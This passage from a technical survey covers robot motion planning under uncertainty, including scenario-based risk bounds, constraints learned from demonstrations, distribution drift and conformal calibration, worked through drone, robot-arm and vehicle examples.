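Across 200 random problems, the planners ranked in the same order as in the 2020 arm test. The planner in the last row uses a neural network that has learned how obstacles are usually arranged, for example that pipes tend to run the full width of a cabinet. This knowledge plays a similar role to the demonstrations in the 2020 test. On a real arm, with 20 runs per task, the network's predictions cut the average time from 360 to 176 seconds for the pipes and from 408 to 138 seconds for the shelf.

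The predictions worked better as penalties than as strict prohibitions. When Saleem and colleagues dropped the collision hypothesis sets and ruled out every movement through a cell with a predicted occupancy above 0.8, the success rates were 82% and 89%. False predictions sometimes blocked every route to the goal, which is how a pessimistic planner gets stuck.

Theory also supports using each observation to update beliefs about other places. In *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, Zhou and Ceyhan (2025) prove that a planner that accounts for the correlation between obstacles has an expected total cost no higher than one that ignores it, under their model of uncertain obstacles. The theorem doesn't imply a gap as large as the one in the 2020 arm test.

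*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) also measured excessive caution, in 30 minutes of simulated driving past about 900 possible obstacles, most of which did not exist. One planner treated every detection as real. The other planned a separate branch for each combination of real and false obstacles and took their probabilities into account. Both had a higher cost than a planner that knew which obstacles were real, but branching reduced this extra cost by 65% when 90% of detections were false, and by 74% when 75% were false. The car still avoided every real obstacle.

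*StochSIPP* (Kemisetti, Shperberg and Sung, 2026) compared a branching policy with cautious and risk-taking planners on 50 simulated maps. Each map had a long safe route and a short route through a gate that was open half the time. The robot could see the gate before it had to choose. The branching policy always reached the goal, after 11.6 time steps on average. The cautious planners always took the long route and needed 14.1. The risk-taking planners always chose the short route and succeeded in only 49.7% of trials, with an average recorded time of 6.9.

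These results mainly show the value of reacting to an observation, because the other planners chose a path before starting and never replanned. An optimistic planner that could replan would also have taken the long route if it saw the gate was closed. In trials where every planner succeeded, the branching policy took 7.9 steps and the risk-taking planners took 6.9, so checking the gate added about one step.

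When every route had an uncertain gate, the planners that required each movement to be at least 70% likely to be safe found no plan, while the branching policy still succeeded every time. But the branching policy took much longer to compute when more uncertain passages were visible at once. Solving the problem took 0.002 seconds with two visible passages and 40 seconds with six, and larger cases did not finish within the time limit.

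## When do the guarantees stop holding?

The scenario bounds assume that the sampled constraints and the real one come from the same distribution. The quadrotor test met this assumption by drawing its true constraints from the planner's own belief, but in real use nothing guarantees that the two match.

### When the belief is wrong

Suppose the drone believes that obstacle heights are uniform between 0 and 1 metre, but real heights are uniform between 0 and 1.2 metres. With the 132 sampled heights that ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶ require, it flies at 0.992 metres on average. The risk at that height would be 0.75% if the belief were correct, but it is actually (1.2 − 0.992)/1.2, or about 17%.

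The guarantee should fail for at most one sample in a million, but here it fails for every sample. The drone never flies above 1 metre, and even at 1 metre the true risk is 16.7%. More samples from the same belief only bring the drone closer to 1 metre.

Fresh samples from the belief wouldn't reveal the error either. Real obstacles would, since a drone at 1 metre has only a 2.6% chance of clearing 20 in a row. If there is only one obstacle, the drone may reveal the error only by hitting it. A collision at 1 metre would at least show that the belief was wrong, because it rules out every height the belief allowed. The robot arm's error was revealed in the same way, when the arm hit a box outside its model.

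Even if the belief is wrong, the true risk is at most V + δ, where δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the belief and the true distribution give to any event. For the drone, δ is one sixth. An error of one percentage point matters little to a designer who accepts a 10% risk, but it raises a guaranteed limit of 0.1% to 1.1%.

### What safe demonstrations leave open

A belief based on demonstrations is often wide. Every state the demonstrator visits must be safe, but the path gives little information about constraints it never touches. Under the KKT conditions, an inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero, so it has no effect on the path. An obstacle well away from the path could therefore have almost any shape.

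Even unlimited safe demonstrations can leave the constraint ambiguous. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set, where the robot has already failed, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which failure is unavoidable. A competent demonstrator avoids both, and Qadri and colleagues prove that the best policies for avoiding the failure set are also the best for avoiding the whole tube. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which of the two the demonstrator had in mind.

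They also prove that an idealised learning algorithm recovers the tube. The algorithm marks a state as unsafe if an unconstrained robot would visit it but the demonstrator does not. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's behaviour is varied enough to cover every state from which it can still avoid failure.

The tube depends on how the robot moves. One vehicle simulated by Janson and colleagues needs 40.5 metres to stop from its top speed, so a careful driver never travels that fast within 40.5 metres of a wall ahead. A learner would therefore mark those states as unsafe. A vehicle that brakes five times as hard needs only 8.1 metres, so the learned constraint would make it slow down about 32 metres too early.

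In simulations, Qadri and colleagues learned a constraint from about 200 demonstrations of a car steering around a circular obstacle. It resembled the tube that they computed directly. For an agile car, the constraint nearly matched the obstacle, and for a less agile car it was noticeably larger. Using the less agile car's constraint on the agile one gives an overly cautious plan, or none at all. The reverse transfer works better, as long as the planner takes the less agile car's dynamics into account. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of the constraints mark as unsafe, but they leave this for future work.

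A planner can also request demonstrations that would resolve its uncertainty. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) fits a Gaussian process to the places where demonstrations touch the constraint. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm draws several plausible constraints from this model and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then chooses a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path between them should touch the real constraint near that point. The demonstrator performs the task, and the algorithm updates the model and repeats.

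In a simulated quadcopter task, the resulting model misclassified 0.8% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 5.8% when the starts and goals were random. With a simpler vehicle and three obstacle shapes, the error was at most 0.4%, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% for random starts and goals. The improvement came mainly near the obstacles' boundaries, where accuracy matters most because an optimised plan tends to run along them. The method requires a demonstrator who can perform the requested tasks.

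In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) look for evidence of unsafe states without sending a robot into them. Their method learns the robot's dynamics from safe demonstrations and then simulates small changes to the demonstrator's actions. If a change would have earned a higher reward, the demonstrator presumably had a reason to avoid it, so the method treats the simulated path as a constraint violation.

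If the demonstrator behaves optimally and the simulation is accurate, including its estimate of later rewards, then a path that earns more reward than the demonstrator's must break a constraint, because otherwise the demonstrator's choice would not have been optimal. But this shows only that the path breaks the constraint somewhere, while training raises the estimated violation averaged over the whole path.

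On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those from an earlier method, even though the earlier method was also given recordings that could include unsafe behaviour. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 time steps per 1,000-step episode, but they didn't reach zero on any task. The newer method requires the demonstrator's reward to be known, and the quality of its simulated paths depends on how accurate the learned dynamics are away from the demonstrations. It also produces a single estimate of the constraint instead of a distribution, so a planner can't draw scenarios from it.

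### When the distribution drifts

A belief that was correct when the planner drew its samples can become outdated. In power systems, for example, forecasts of renewable generation are more uncertain further into the future. *Sample Complexity of Chance Constrained Optimization in Dynamic Environment* (Shukla, Zhang and Xie, 2024) allows each scenario to come from a different distribution and bounds the plan's risk under the next distribution.

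They assume that these distributions are all within a Wasserstein distance ρ of one another. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Raising every obstacle by 1 centimetre gives a distance of 1 centimetre, and so does raising 1% of the obstacles by 1 metre.

To allow for drift, the planner adds a margin r to each scenario, so that the plan must satisfy the constraint for every value of θ within r of the sampled one. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ρ/r of the probability can have moved further than r. If a plan's risk under the new distribution is above ε, it therefore violates each widened scenario with probability above ε − ρ/r. The older convex bound then becomes

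Pr(V > ε) ≤ C(N, d)(1 − ε + ρ/r)^(N−d).

(The theorem as printed has a different expression, which gets worse as N grows. The proof supports the version here.)

With one decision variable, ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, this bound requires 182 samples if there is no drift. With a drift of 1 centimetre and a margin of 20 centimetres, ρ/r is 5%, so the bound requires 387 samples and the drone has to fly 20 centimetres higher. A margin of 5 centimetres would give no guarantee at any sample size, because ρ/r would be 20%, which exceeds ε. The margin must be greater than ρ/ε, so at ε = 1%, a drift of 1 centimetre requires a margin of more than a metre.

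This can be far more than the drone needs. The distance between a distribution of heights up to 1 metre and one of heights up to 1.2 metres is 10 centimetres, so a guarantee at ε = 0.1 requires a margin of more than a metre. But an altitude of 1.08 metres would be enough. The bound is cautious because it covers every distribution within that distance, including one that raises 10% of the obstacles by a metre.

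Shukla and colleagues extend the 2018 non-convex guarantee in the same way. If every scenario has the same margin, the risk bound rises by ρ/r. For 500 scenarios, a complexity of 5 and β = 10⁻⁶, a ρ/r of 5% raises the bound from 8.9% to 13.9%. Another version allows a separate distance for each scenario, so the planner can give older scenarios wider margins. These results make the scenario bounds distributionally robust, meaning they hold for every distribution within the stated distance. But the planner has to know ρ, and past data alone can't show how far the distribution will move next.

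### When the plan changes the constraints

A plan can also change the distribution. Pedestrians may keep further away from a fast robot, and attackers may adapt to a new defence. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, write P_x for the distribution that results from plan x. They look for a self-consistent plan, meaning a plan x that is the best of all plans that meet the chance constraint under P_x.

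Suppose warehouse staff stack boxes higher when the drone flies higher, so that the heights are uniform between 0 and 0.5 + 0.4x metres when it flies at x metres. For a 10% risk, the drone's best response is to fly at 0.45 + 0.36x metres. At 0.703 metres, the drone's best response to the resulting boxes is to stay at the same altitude, so this altitude is self-consistent.

A drone that starts at 0.2 metres and keeps replanning approaches this altitude, but its risk is above 10% at every step because the staff respond to each new plan.

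| Round | New altitude | Risk with the old boxes | Risk after the staff respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 m | 10% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 0.638 m | 10% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 0.680 m | 10% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 0.695 m | 10% | 10.7% |

Zhu and Han's finite-sample guarantee has the same limitation. They apply the 2008 theorem to samples from the distribution that the previous plan produced, so the guarantee bounds the new plan's risk only under that distribution. They also assume that the probability of meeting the constraint changes by at most L for each unit of change in the plan, so the new plan's true risk exceeds its risk under the old distribution by at most L times the size of the change. A planner that changes its plan in small steps therefore keeps the extra risk small.

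If the planner could compute the best response exactly, replanning would converge whenever a change in the old plan changed the new one by at most K times as much, for some fixed K below 1. In the box example, K is 0.36. If the boxes rose by 1.2 metres for each metre of altitude, K would be 1.08 and the drone would have to keep climbing. In the theory, K is smaller when the distribution responds weakly to the plan and when the objective is strongly curved.

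Zhu and Han use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a self-consistent plan exists. The theorem requires the set of best responses to be convex, which they don't check. Chance constraints can make the set non-convex, as they do for the drone that can pass on either side. The result is more secure when each distribution has only one best response.

Their convergence proof for sampled constraints also assumes that the scenario plan approaches the best chance-constrained plan as the sample grows. In the box example, the drone's altitude would approach the robust altitude of about 0.833 metres, where the risk is close to zero, rather than the best chance-constrained altitude of 0.703 metres. Replanning can still converge in such cases, but to a more cautious plan than the theorem predicts.

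### Risk over many plans

If 100 independent plans each have a 1% chance of violating a constraint, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the plans are dependent, it can be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

The overall risk across repeated runs is lowest when a drone repeats one plan over the same obstacle, because if the first crossing is safe, the rest are too. It is highest when a robot in a corridor with 100 doors, one of them locked, tries a different door each day. Each day's plan has a 1% risk, but over 100 days the robot is certain to reach the locked door.

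A drone that keeps the same altitude over a new obstacle each time falls between these extremes. Calafiore's general formula covers this case. If one of N sampled constraints always determines the plan, the probability that the plan satisfies M new constraints is N/(N + M). With 99 samples, the average risk is 1% per crossing, and the chance of at least one collision in 100 crossings is about 50%. If the drone drew new samples and replanned before each crossing, that chance would be 63%.

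The expected number of collisions is one in either case. Reusing the plan concentrates them in the drones with unlucky samples, which collide repeatedly, while other drones may never collide. The difference shrinks when more scenarios determine the plan, since the risk then varies less between samples. With ten support scenarios and 999 samples, the average risk is again 1%, and the chance of at least one violation in 100 uses is 62%.

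If the dependence between plans is unknown, the planner can divide a total risk budget among them. To keep the total risk to at most 5% over 100 plans, it can allow each plan a risk of 0.05%. This works under any dependence, because the chance of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the individual risks.

Another option is to treat a whole mission as one scenario, as Safe Horizon MPC does for four seconds of pedestrian movement. For 100 crossings at a single altitude, 19 sampled missions keep the average risk for the whole mission at 5%. Each mission contains 100 obstacles, so the drone still needs 1,900 heights, about as many as with a divided budget. The advantage is that the sampled missions include any dependence between the obstacles.

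The failure probability allowed by the confidence parameter β also accumulates across plans. Safe Horizon MPC makes 20 plans a second with β = 0.01, so the theory allows the risk bound to fail once every five seconds on average. With β = 10⁻⁶, it would allow about one failure every 14 hours.

### Hazards too rare for the sample

Certifying a very small risk ε requires a very large sample, because the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε. A larger sample is more likely to contain constraints that no plan can satisfy together.

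For example, suppose the belief spreads 1% of the probability evenly between 1 and 20 metres, and there is a ceiling at 5 metres. A drone flying just below the ceiling has a risk of 0.79%, which meets a limit of 1%. To certify that limit with β = 10⁻⁶, the drone draws 1,375 heights. The chance that none of them is above 5 metres is about one in 54,000, so the scenario program almost never has a solution, even though an acceptable plan exists.

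Discarding the tallest heights can restore a solution, but the planner then needs many more samples, roughly 100,000 in this example, to distinguish a risk of 0.79% from one of 1%. If the designer wanted a risk of 0.1%, no sample size would help, because no altitude under the ceiling is that safe.

### Calibrating a margin on real outcomes

Conformal prediction replaces the belief with recorded outcomes. It starts with any prediction, however poor, and measures how wrong it was in n held-out cases. The size of each error is its score. For a failure rate of ε, the rule, as Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025) state it in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, is to use as the margin the score in position

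⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 cases and ε = 0.1, this is the 91st smallest score. If the new case comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore within the margin with probability at least 91/101, or 90.1%.

This corrects for the drone's mistaken belief, even though the drone never learns the correct distribution. Suppose the drone plans to fly at 0.99 metres, then measures 99 real obstacles whose heights are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.2 metres. Each score is an obstacle's height minus 0.99 metres. At ε = 0.1 the rule selects the 90th smallest score, which is 0.09 metres on average. Adding this to the planned height raises the drone to about 1.08 metres, where the true risk is 10%.

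The rule amounts to a scenario program with one decision variable, the margin, in which the planner discards the largest scores. Calafiore shows that both methods give the same risk distribution. If the planner discards r of n scores and the scores vary continuously, the risk follows a Beta(r + 1, n − r) distribution. Lützow and colleagues also cite three works from 2024 and 2025 that recover conformal guarantees from scenario theory. The same logic applies to the policy certified on 300 held-out environments, where the guaranteed performance was the worst result among them.

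The usual conformal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it has no confidence parameter β. With 100 cases and nine discarded scores, the average risk is 9.9%, but about one in 18 calibration sets gives a risk above 15%. A designer who will reuse the margin many times can use the Beta distribution to get a guarantee with a chosen β.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot with known obstacle positions but an inaccurate model of its own motion. For each of 100 calibration problems, the method finds ten plans that work in the model and runs them on the true system. Each problem's score is the largest gap between the predicted and actual states at any time in any of its ten plans. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by a margin computed from these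 scores, shrinks the goal region by the same amount, and solves the tightened problem with the inaccurate model.

The score takes the worst error across many plans because the planner chooses its plan after the margin is set, and the error of a single plan wouldn't account for that choice. In theory, the score should cover every plan that works in the model. That is generally impossible to compute, so the score uses ten plans, which makes the guarantee approximate.

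In simulations of a drone with a learned motion model and random disturbances, the share of plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% to 100% as the required level rose from 30% to 90%. A planner that ignored the model's errors succeeded about 55% of the time on the same problems. Higher required levels widened the margins, and the planner found plans for fewer problems.

These success rates count only the problems for which the planner found a plan, whereas the conformal guarantee averages over all problems. If the planner solved only half the problems and all the failures were in that half, a 10% failure rate overall would mean a 20% failure rate among the plans the robot carried out. This didn't happen in the tests, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

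Conformal prediction also has difficulty with rare hazards. If ε is below 1/(n + 1), the rule requires a score beyond the largest one recorded, so the margin is infinite and the tightened problem has no solution. With 100 calibration problems, the lowest possible failure level is about 1%, and a level of 0.1% needs at least 999 problems. Natraj and colleagues tested failure levels of 10% and above.

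The method of Natraj and colleagues also assumes, much as scenario theory does, that the calibration problems and the new problem are independent draws from one distribution. That distribution can be unknown, but it must not change. If the drone calibrates its altitude to 1.08 metres at one site and then moves to another where obstacle heights range up to 1.5 metres, it will hit 28% of the obstacles.
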